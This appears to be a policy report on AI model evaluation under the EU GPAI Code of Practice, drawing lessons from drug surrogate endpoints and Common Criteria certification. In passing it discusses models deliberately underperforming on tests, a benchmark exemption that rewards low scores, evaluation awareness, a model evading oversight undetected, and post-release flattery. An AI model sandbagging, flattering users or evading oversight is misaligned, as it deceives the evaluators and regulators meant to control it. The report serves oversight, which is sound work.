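Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is accurate within the test, which depends on, for instance, a large enough sample and questions that were not in the training data. It is externally valid if the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, and reproducible if other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed all three criteria for EU evaluations, and found no standards at the time for the quality of such tests.

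The elicitation rules, by contrast, can become more demanding without a committee meeting, because evaluators must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If criminals find a new way to draw dangerous knowledge out of a model, evaluators have to catch up. They must also reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.

| Provision | What it requires | Goal or method |
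|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | State-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing | A goal, with eight kinds of method as examples |
| Appendix 3.1 | Validity and reproducibility | A goal |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation at least as skilled as that of relevant attackers | A goal that rises with attackers' skill |
| Appendix 3.4 | Qualified teams with enough access, time and computing power | A goal, with suggested figures such as 20 business days |
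| Appendix 3.5 | Independent external evaluators as well as internal ones | A procedure, with two exceptions |
| Appendix 2.2 | For an exemption, benchmark scores no higher than an earlier model's | A method |
| Measure 8.1 | Clear responsibility for risk within the company | A goal, with a list of arrangements presumed to meet it |

Measure 3.2 gives examples of evaluation methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it). The list does not include interpretability audits, but it is not exhaustive, and Appendix 3.4 provides for access to a model's internal signals where appropriate.

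Two exceptions weaken the rule on external evaluators. A company may go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The other exception applies if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. A model counts only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no change that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on a set of "light-weight benchmarks".

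Under the Code, a benchmark score helps decide whether an outsider examines the model at all. If the old and new models both score 99% on a test of hacking skill, the comparison shows no difference, although the new model may be far more capable on harder tasks. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude a saturated one, but the company chooses the benchmarks. The exemption from outside examination also reverses the usual incentive to score high. A low score brings the exemption, so a company gains if its testers do not try very hard to bring out the model's ability.

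### Revising the Code

The chapter sets deadlines for companies to review their own documents but no date for reviewing the chapter itself. The Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating revision. The drafting chairs recommended a regular cycle, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in "very rare and exceptional cases" and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between.

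Revising the Code every two years is probably often enough because it consists mainly of goals, though two years is a long time for a benchmark, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. The chairs wanted a regular cycle partly to make the rules more predictable for companies. Most of the technical detail would then change through guidance, which the AI Office can issue faster than it can revise the Code. Companies are likely to treat that guidance as binding in practice, since the AI Office also enforces the Act.

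### Compliance in 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

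Outsiders cannot easily judge how well signatories test. The AI Office receives full Model Reports, but the public gets only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but a company's description of its own compliance is weak evidence. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power.

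Enforcing a state-of-the-art duty takes more expert inspectors than enforcing a fixed test, because somebody has to read each company's reasons and recognise poor ones. The Commission launched an enforcement team of 38 people in July (McNeil 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). A year earlier, the drafting chairs had supported 100 for the AI safety unit alone, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. If the AI Office has too few inspectors, it will be tempted to define an acceptable test in advance.

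The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where it discusses the Code with signatories. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the members when it first met in January 2026, and its tasks include coordinating on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). At the fourth meeting, in July, the Office discussed how information about models in real use could complement tests before release (CADE, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). Such information is useful because it may reveal failures that a test missed. The Taskforce is also the natural place for companies to agree on a shared best practice, but the AI Office will have to remember that the Code requires more than shared best practice.

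The Office has begun to develop a scoring system for the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal in July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* notes that the Office's views may change as the field develops. Scores would help companies avoid hiring evaluators who are incompetent or not independent. But if the Office gives much weight to past work, the scores could also favour established firms over a small group with a new method and no track record.

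A second project shows the advantage of flexible wording. In January 2027 the Office will hold a workshop on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks experts to describe the state of the art, including how much access evaluators need and when a company may delay publication. The Code does not mention embedded evaluation, but the Office can start to expect it without rewriting the Code if it concludes that the practice has become part of the state of the art.

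### Harmonised standards as the safe route

A harmonised standard, which the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, would change these incentives. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal obligations that the standard covers. The presumption applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. Article 55 lets companies rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the Code's state-of-the-art duty may be temporary.

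Suppose that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion has invented a better test and is thinking of using it in place of the standard one. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance that the AI Office will reject the new test and impose the maximum fine. The expected cost is

0.02 × €600 million = €12 million

on top of what the company spends on developing and defending the test. The standard test carries almost none of this risk. The developer could run both, but then it pays twice, and its finance department will want to know what the second test is for. Nobody has banned the better method, and the duty in Article 55 is as flexible as before. Companies converge on the standard because it is the cheapest way to be safe from a fine.

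A small version of this has already happened within the Code. Measure 8.1 requires companies to define who is responsible for managing risk, but leaves them considerable freedom in how they do so. The next part of the measure describes specific arrangements, such as a board committee for oversight and an executive with no responsibility for product development, and a company with all of them is presumed to comply. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turned the measure into practical recommendations and "a detailed checklist". The move from a general duty to a checklist took 15 months. This need not cause harm, because sensible ways of dividing responsibility change slowly and companies had good reason to want clarification, but the same process would be much riskier for cyber evaluations.

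A standard would do less damage if it set goals, such as reporting uncertainty and testing on unseen questions, and left the choice of tasks open. The presumption also does not cover risks that the standard omits. EU law allows the Commission to withdraw the reference to a defective standard, which removes the legal protection without waiting for a new edition. But this would leave companies without a safe way to comply for a time, and they would complain. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration have promised to comply with standards that authorities recognise, which would spread the influence of a European standard beyond the EU.

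### Delays at JTC 21

JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC, is responsible for Europe's AI standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards to support the rules on high-risk systems, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The request did not cover the evaluation of general-purpose models, so even if JTC 21 met it in full, OpenAI or Google would still have no harmonised standard for testing a frontier model under Article 55.

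The committee missed its April 2025 deadline for the standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that won approval in the public enquiry could be published without a separate formal vote. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, largely because the standards were late.

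Slow drafting has kept a test for frontier models from being locked in too early, but it also suggests that later revisions will be slow. When the Commission requested the standards, GPT-4 was two months old. The Commission allowed just under two years for the work, and the target set in October 2025 extended that to about three and a half. The October measures show that standards bodies can shorten their procedures, but they did so under pressure from a legal deadline, when companies were about to face obligations with no standard to follow. Once a standard exists, companies can comply, and that pressure disappears even if the test has stopped working.

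### What existing benchmarks would cover

A committee that had to write a standard for general-purpose models quickly would probably start with benchmarks already in use. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well widely used benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. They used a language model to classify 194,955 benchmark questions by which of these each question tests, if any, and validated the model's classifications.

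In the revised version of the paper, on average 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up, and 31.2% tested unreliable performance, leaving less than a tenth for everything else. No question in the collection tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, all of which are central to the Code's loss-of-control category.

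The percentages are less reliable than the zeros because they depend considerably on how the researchers classify and average. In the study's first version, discriminatory bias was the second-largest category, with 28.9% of the questions. The number of questions is also a poor measure of quality, since one demanding test can reveal more than ten thousand easy ones. The study covers popular benchmarks from 2025 or earlier, which leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and most specialised tests of agents. Some of those address the missing risks, such as RepliBench, a set of self-replication tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025.

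Even so, the study identifies a danger for anyone drafting a standard. The most popular and repeatable tests cover the subjects that matter least to the systemic-risk rules, and a committee under time pressure will find those tests the easiest to agree on. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development, but proposes using them, together with capability measures, as triggers for identifying models that pose such risks. If the Commission did this with today's benchmarks, a model that was very good at evading oversight might not set off the trigger.

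## Surrogate endpoints in drug approval

Drug regulators have relied for decades on trials that measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, tumour size or heart rhythm, instead of whether patients live longer or feel better. Because doctors can later count how many patients died, medicine has unusually good evidence of how often surrogate endpoints are misleading and how long regulators take to respond.

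### Why regulators accept a proxy

Deaths take a long time to count, and in many trials they are rare. Suppose that a new heart drug cuts the share of patients who die within a year from 5% to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each group in the trial needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, which here comes to about 6,700. If the same drug raises the share of patients with normal blood pressure from 40% to 60%, about 95 patients per group are enough, and the result may be ready in weeks.

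Surrogates also help when the true outcome can be invasive or expensive to measure, as Prentice (1989) noted in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A death years after treatment is hard to interpret if the patient has had other treatments since. Weir and Taylor (2022) add in *Informed decision‐making* that patients want new drugs sooner and that companies save money on smaller trials. A regulator who insisted on survival data for every drug would keep some good ones from patients who could not wait.

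### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely to die suddenly, so many doctors inferred that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985 for a dangerous rhythm disorder. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that advertisements for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, played down the risk that the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm, and that doctors came to use both widely for benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated in April 1989 that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. Habit and marketing, rather than any rule, led doctors to keep treating the suppression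 of extra beats as a proxy for saving lives.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research body, decided to test the belief. A pilot study with 500 patients had checked that drugs could suppress the beats, and the full trial began enrolling in 1987. According to its summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients could enroll if they had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour with few or no symptoms, and had hearts that pumped out at most 55% of their blood with each beat (40% if the attack was at least 90 days earlier).

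Every patient first went through a run-in phase, in which doctors tried the study drugs and recorded the heartbeat with a portable monitor. Patients went on to the main trial only if they tolerated a drug and it removed at least 80% of their extra beats and 90% of their short runs of rapid beats. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 of them (75%) had achieved suppression and joined the main trial, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then assigned these patients at random to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore passed the proxy test, which gave the theory its best chance of success.

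In April the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for most of the difference, with 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

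It is less certain why the drugs killed people, and the investigators left the question open. Maloney suggested that the drugs might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more likely to fail when its blood supply was briefly cut. Consistent with this, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* later reported that rhythm disturbances and episodes of poor blood supply were about as frequent in both groups but more often fatal on the drugs. The extra beats may also have been largely a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little for the damage. Beta blockers, an older class of heart drug, did improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A regulator who judged heart drugs by extra beats alone could therefore have preferred the lethal drugs to beta blockers.

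The trial continued with moricizine, which had shown no significant excess of deaths by 1989. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The investigators stopped that part early too.

The FDA acted quickly once the deaths were known. The safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989, and the FDA had issued a public warning by 25 April. But flecainide had already been on sale for about four years. Without a trial that counted deaths, the drugs might have stayed in use for a long time, because doctors could see the beats disappear from the recording, while a death caused by the drugs could easily look like a death from heart disease.

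*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* traces how guidelines later extended the warning well beyond the patients in the trial, to related drugs and many other kinds of heart disease, without direct data. It also describes how later trials excluded patients with those conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes a similar complaint. The caution may still be right, as nobody has shown that flecainide is safe in all these conditions. But excluding these patients from trials prevented researchers from gathering the evidence that could have changed the guidelines.

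### Prentice's criterion

Prentice published a definition of a surrogate in April 1989, the same month that the safety board saw the deaths. Doctors had commonly justified a proxy by its correlation with the true outcome. Prentice's definition was much harder to satisfy because it required that a treatment's lack of effect on the surrogate be a valid reason to conclude that it has no effect on the true outcome.

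Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient receives. Prentice's two working conditions can then take this form:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

The inequality means only that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The equation means that for anyone who knows a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient had adds nothing to the forecast. The whole effect of the treatment on survival has to pass through the surrogate. Prentice wrote the equation in terms of the death rate λ at each time t, given the patient's surrogate history up to then:

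λ(t | S(t), Z) = λ(t | S(t))

A hypothetical drug shows why correlation is too weak a test. Among 1,000 untreated heart patients, 200 have few extra heartbeats, and 1% of them die within a year. The other 800 have many, and 10% of them die. The drug moves 600 patients from the worse group to the better one, and removing the extra beats does protect them. However, the drug also raises every patient's risk of death by 8 percentage points through a separate effect.

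| | Few extra beats | Many extra beats | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients without the drug | 2 deaths among 200 (1%) | 80 deaths among 800 (10%) | 82 |
| 1,000 patients on the drug | 72 deaths among 800 (9%) | 36 deaths among 200 (18%) | 108 |

A forecast based on the untreated patients would predict 8 + 20 = 28 deaths on the drug. The actual number is 108, 26 more than with no treatment. Even on the drug, patients with few extra beats do better than the rest, so a doctor who looked only at treated patients would find that the proxy still predicted who did better. Prentice's equation fails in the left-hand column, where the risk is 1% without the drug and 9% with it.

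Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes how it can arise even when the surrogate has a real causal effect on the outcome, as in the invented example. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule it out. Better surrogate results must go with better outcomes, the treatment must improve the surrogate or leave it unchanged across its whole range, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones with the same surrogate result. The last condition is hard to check because it requires data on the true outcome, which the surrogate was meant to replace.

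Whether a surrogate meets the criterion also depends on the treatment. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage meets the criterion only if the treatments affect survival solely through the tumour, so life-threatening side effects would rule it out. A proxy that was reliable for ten similar drugs may therefore fail for an eleventh that works differently.

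Few proxies can meet such a strict test, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 checklist, describes the criterion as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Researchers now more often pool many trials to measure how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. Weir and Taylor describe a related measure, the smallest improvement in the surrogate needed to predict any improvement in the outcome. These methods allow for an imperfect proxy, but they require many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome.

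### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

The FDA accepts a weak proxy for a limited time under its accelerated approval pathway, created in 1992. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial shows no benefit. Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, and the surrogate for them is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

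Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of a drug. For 20 (43%), there was evidence after more than five years that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval. It had withdrawn 10, and the other 7 were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

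Some of the remaining 57% may still help patients. Some trials were still running, and others may have been too small or too short to detect a benefit, as AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) points out. The basis for the conversions is more worrying. Of 48 approvals that the FDA converted to regular approval between 2013 and 2023, 19 rested on longer survival. For another 28, the promised confirmation was a second proxy, mostly progression-free survival, which measures how long patients live before their cancer grows. The FDA converted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Cliff, the study's senior author, warned that the FDA loses much of its leverage after conversion, since withdrawing a drug with regular approval is harder.

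Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) counted patients as well as approvals in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had early access to cancer drugs through the pathway. About 45% of them received a drug for a use that had been shown to extend survival, and 17% received one for a use that was later withdrawn. The estimated gain was 76,164 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for more than two-thirds of the gain.

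These figures are the best argument for accepting a proxy provisionally, because patients would have lost most of those years if the FDA had waited for survival data. But the figures are estimates based on simple survival curves. When a prescription could have been for more than one use, the researchers assigned it to the use with a proven survival benefit, which may make the pathway look better than it was. The cost per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

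The FDA approved Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in people whose small cell lung cancer had returned or grown after chemotherapy. In the confirmatory trial, half of those on Zepzelca alone were still alive after 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for those on older chemotherapy, though Zepzelca caused fewer serious side effects (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The company announced the result on 12 June 2026, six years after the approval, and the FDA withdrew approval for this use on 30 September, less than four months later.

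### Late trials and the 2022 reform

Long waits like Zepzelca's are common. Of 177 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021, 54% missed their due date, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Once a drug is on sale, the company earns money whether or not the trial progresses, and it may lose that income if the trial finishes with a bad result. Patients also have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive a drug they can already get from their doctor.

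*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, which examined 102 cancer approvals converted to full approval by August 2024, found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs. The least beneficial drugs, which most need checking, are therefore likely to wait longest for confirmation.

Some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trials more than a year after approval, according to Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. Congress responded in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, set conditions for the trial, and use a faster procedure to withdraw a failed drug. The law leaves much to the agency's judgement, since the FDA may demand an early start only "as appropriate", a phrase quoted in AgencyIQ's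 *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*.

The reform still allows approval based on surrogate endpoints but changes when confirmatory trials must begin. This is a sensible change, because a company that has already enrolled its patients has little to gain from delay. It is too early to repeat Liu's five-year count for drugs approved under the new law. Withdrawals were already getting faster before the law, with the average time from approval to withdrawal falling from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period of Liu's study. In January 2026, overdue confirmatory trials were still common, including some for diseases with tens of thousands of US patients.

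Follow-up studies outside the accelerated pathway have the same weakness. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 on condition that the company run a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that the company had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025. In the meantime, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

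### The QT interval as an international proxy

Accelerated approval is an American procedure that Congress could amend alone, but the ICH E14 guideline needed international agreement. Drug regulators and industry associations agree on common testing requirements through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which began with Europe, Japan and the United States. E14, adopted in May 2005, covers the risk that a drug not meant to treat heart rhythm disorders will disturb the heart's rhythm.

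Its proxy is the QT interval, the time the ventricles take to contract and recover electrically, which doctors read from an electrocardiogram (ECG). It usually lasts about 400 milliseconds, and researchers correct it for heart rate. Some drugs lengthen it, and a few of these cause torsades de pointes, a rapid heart rhythm that can kill. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, left the US market in the late 1990s for this reason, and cisapride, a heartburn drug, soon followed.

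Torsades is too rare for researchers to measure its frequency in an ordinary trial. If a drug causes it in a proportion p of patients, a trial needs about 3/p patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 people, several times more than most companies test before approval. Regulators therefore had good reason to want a proxy that companies could measure in a small study.

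E14 therefore introduced the "thorough QT study", usually done in healthy volunteers. The volunteers receive the new drug at a normal dose and at a much higher one, a placebo, and a drug already known to lengthen the interval slightly, most often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. The antibiotic is included to test whether the study can detect a small effect. If it cannot, finding no effect from the new drug means little.

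The study is negative if, at every time point, the drug's average effect compared with placebo satisfies

average effect + 1.645 × standard error < 10 milliseconds

The left-hand side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If a drug lengthens the QT interval by 6 milliseconds on average, a standard error of 2 puts the upper end at 9.3 and the study is negative, but a standard error of 3 puts it at 10.9 and the study is positive. This makes the limit of 10 stricter than requiring an average effect below 10. It is meant to detect average effects of around 5 milliseconds, because drugs with smaller effects did not appear to cause torsades.

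A drug can still be approved after a positive thorough QT study, but the company must collect more ECGs in later trials, and the label may carry a warning. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug nilotinib, for example, with a prominent warning about the QT interval. Such a warning could destroy the market for a hay fever drug, however, and the study alone can cost millions of dollars. Companies learned to look for QT problems much earlier. A companion guideline, S7B, recommended a laboratory test of whether a drug blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells through which potassium flows as the heart recovers between beats. Blocking it tends to lengthen the QT interval, so companies dropped many hERG blockers before any human had taken them.

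Critics in industry, universities and the FDA came to think that this practice was discarding useful drugs. Verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks hERG but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel with the opposite effect. Ranolazine, used for chest pain, lengthens the QT interval somewhat but also seems to carry little risk. A company that screened only for hERG blocking today might reject both. Nobody has a reliable count of the drugs lost, because companies seldom publish their reasons for abandoning a compound and nobody knows what it would have done in patients.

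### Revising ICH E14

In July 2013 researchers from the FDA, industry and universities met near Washington to propose a replacement, the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA). Laboratories would measure a drug's effect on several of the heart's ion channels and feed the results into a computer model of a human heart cell. Tests on heart cells grown from human stem cells, and ECGs from early human trials, would then show whether the model had missed anything. CiPA would estimate the risk of torsades itself. Researchers chose 28 existing drugs of known high, intermediate or low risk, used 12 to build the model and kept 16 to test it.

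CiPA's supporters hoped to make the thorough QT study unnecessary within about two years. In December 2015 ICH let companies avoid this separate study by using a different method from CiPA's. Companies could take ECGs during the first human trials, plot the change in QT against the concentration of drug in the blood, and estimate the effect at the highest concentration a patient was likely to reach. A trial with 20 volunteers had shown that this method could detect drugs known to lengthen the interval. The proxy and the 10-millisecond limit remained the same.

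In February 2022 ICH gave laboratory evidence a larger role. If a drug neither blocks hERG at relevant concentrations nor lengthens the QT interval in animals, regulators can count this in its favour when the human data are incomplete, for example because volunteers could not safely take a high dose. ICH also set out how to judge computer models like those CiPA uses. These models can now support a decision about a drug, but they have not replaced the QT interval, and the limit is still 10 milliseconds.

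The length of the revision lag depends on when the evidence against the test became good enough. The 2005 guideline already acknowledged that the QT interval was an imperfect marker of risk. By 2013 experts were proposing a replacement.

| Count from | To the 2015 revision | To the 2022 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of E14, May 2005 | 10 years 7 months | 16 years 9 months |
| CiPA meeting, July 2013 | 2 years 5 months | 8 years 7 months |

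The year 2013 is a fairer starting point for criticizing the guideline, because an imperfect test may still be the best available. Even that date may be unfair to ICH, because CiPA was only a proposal in 2013. The main validation of its computer model appeared in 2019, about three years before the 2022 revision.

The new QT analysis, a cheaper way of measuring the same proxy, was accepted in less than three years. CiPA, which offered a different kind of evidence, took more than eight and was accepted as a supplement. Companies and regulators could check the new QT analysis against the old study and see that the answers agreed. CiPA was supposed to give different answers for some drugs, so its supporters had to show that these were right, with few cases of torsades to check them against. No scandal forced either revision. The main reasons were cost and better laboratory science, and both times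 ICH published the change as questions and answers attached to the guideline, which avoided renegotiating the main text.

Defenders of E14 can point out that no drug approved under the guideline has been withdrawn because of an unexpected risk of torsades, whereas such withdrawals had come in quick succession around the turn of the century. A shared method also spared companies from running different studies for each country. They consider the loss of the abandoned compounds acceptable, especially for minor illnesses with other treatments available.

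The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how strict the test should be. A company that rejected every compound with any effect on hERG would also avoid nearly all cases of torsades, but the patients who went without a useful drug would not appear in the statistics. E14's fault is mainly that the QT interval makes some safe drugs look dangerous, whereas the extra beats in the arrhythmia trial made dangerous drugs look safe.

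### Drug trials and AI evaluations compared

How well an AI evaluation tracks danger depends on what developers do to the model, just as a surrogate endpoint's reliability depends on the treatment. Training on prompts like those in a refusal benchmark can improve the score without reducing the danger, as the arrhythmia drugs improved heart recordings without making patients safer. This can happen without the deliberate gaming usually associated with Goodhart's law, since the doctors who used those drugs wanted to save lives.

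AI evaluators could also copy a check from drug testing. A thorough QT study includes a drug with a known effect on the QT interval, and an AI evaluation could include a model with a known dangerous ability or a deliberately planted flaw. If the testers miss it, they should not trust a clean result on the new model. Evaluation awareness would remain a problem, though heart researchers do not face it because being observed does not change a volunteer's QT interval.

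Provisional approval could work for AI harms that happen often enough to measure. Regulators could let a company release a model after a modest test, on condition that it then measured rates of fraud, dangerous medical advice or harm to vulnerable users. This kind of follow-up is suited to finding failures like the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared only after release. The delays in cancer trials suggest that the company should have the measurement running before release. Speed matters even more for AI, because by the time a six-year confirmatory study like Zepzelca's finished, hardly anyone would still be using the model.

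The comparison fails for catastrophic risks. The arrhythmia trial could correct a mistaken belief because 89 people died and the investigators knew which of them had taken the drugs. A regulator cannot randomly assign some countries to a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and a single failure might do damage that withdrawing the model could not repair. Torsades is a closer comparison because it is too rare to see before approval, but doctors could still report cases once a drug was on sale.

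A long period without a disaster would not validate the test either. If 300 model releases passed without a catastrophe, the rule of three used for torsades would put the upper limit of the risk at about 3/300, or 1% per release. Few people would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe with each release, and even that limit holds only if the next model is no more dangerous than the previous 300.

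## Common Criteria security certification

Since the late 1990s, governments have bought firewalls, smart cards and operating systems under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products. A private laboratory tests the product, a government body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and other countries accept the certificate without repeating the tests. The scheme already has much of what governments are discussing for AI, including outside evaluators, graded levels and mutual recognition.

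### How a product gets its certificate

In 1999 the Common Criteria replaced several older schemes, including separate American and European ones, according to Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification*. A company could then prepare for one evaluation instead of several.

Suppose a company wants to sell a router to the US military. It first decides which parts of the router a testing laboratory will examine, which are called the target of evaluation. The laboratory assumes that everything else, such as an outside server that checks passwords, works properly. The company then writes a security target, a document that sets out the threats, the conditions of use and the security functions it claims for the product. It can write these claims itself or take them from a protection profile, a ready-made list of requirements for one type of product.

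Next the company hires an accredited laboratory, whose evaluators set up the router by following the company's own manual and then test the claims. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience of this work in an American laboratory. An evaluator may connect to a device and find that it supports only nine of the twelve encryption methods listed in its security target. Much of the work involves trying to make the device do things it should refuse to do, such as accept a deliberately broken digital certificate. The laboratory sends a detailed report to the national scheme, which reviews it and publishes a summary with the certificate, but not the full report. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) calls the government reviewers "meta-evaluators" because their job is to oversee the laboratories and keep them consistent.

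The United States, Canada, France, Germany and Britain agreed in October 1998 to recognise each other's certificates up to level 4. By February 2006 the arrangement had 22 members, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's auditors. Nine issued certificates and the other 13 only accepted them. There are now more than 30 members. The standard is voluntary, but buying rules have made it compulsory for some markets. Since July 2002, for example, US agencies have generally had to buy evaluated products for systems that handle classified information or intelligence.

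### What the seven levels measure

The certificates traditionally carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. GAO summarised the levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Main object of the check | What the level involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functions | Independent tests against a specification, and a review of the manuals |
| 2 | Structure | Low to moderate independent assurance |
| 3 | Development method | Evaluators confirm some of the vendor's test results |
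| 4 | Method and design | Evaluators also search for obvious vulnerabilities themselves |
| 5 | Partly formal design | The product must resist moderately capable attackers |
| 6 | Partly formal, verified design | The product must resist highly capable attackers |
| 7 | Formal design | Evaluators confirm all of the vendor's test results |

A level indicates how thoroughly evaluators checked the vendor's claims. It does not indicate how secure the product is, because those claims may be modest or irrelevant to the buyer. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro describes a hypothetical customer who needs software that always paints the screen black. A vendor offers software that has a level 4 certificate showing that it very reliably paints the screen red. Two products' levels are comparable only if both products met the same requirements.

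The US scheme issued a similar warning. The government committee behind the buying rule also told agencies that being on the list of certified products does not by itself mean a product is secure. But a single-digit assurance level is easy to put in an advertisement or a tender, while a security target is long and technical.

### Windows 2000 and its assumed users

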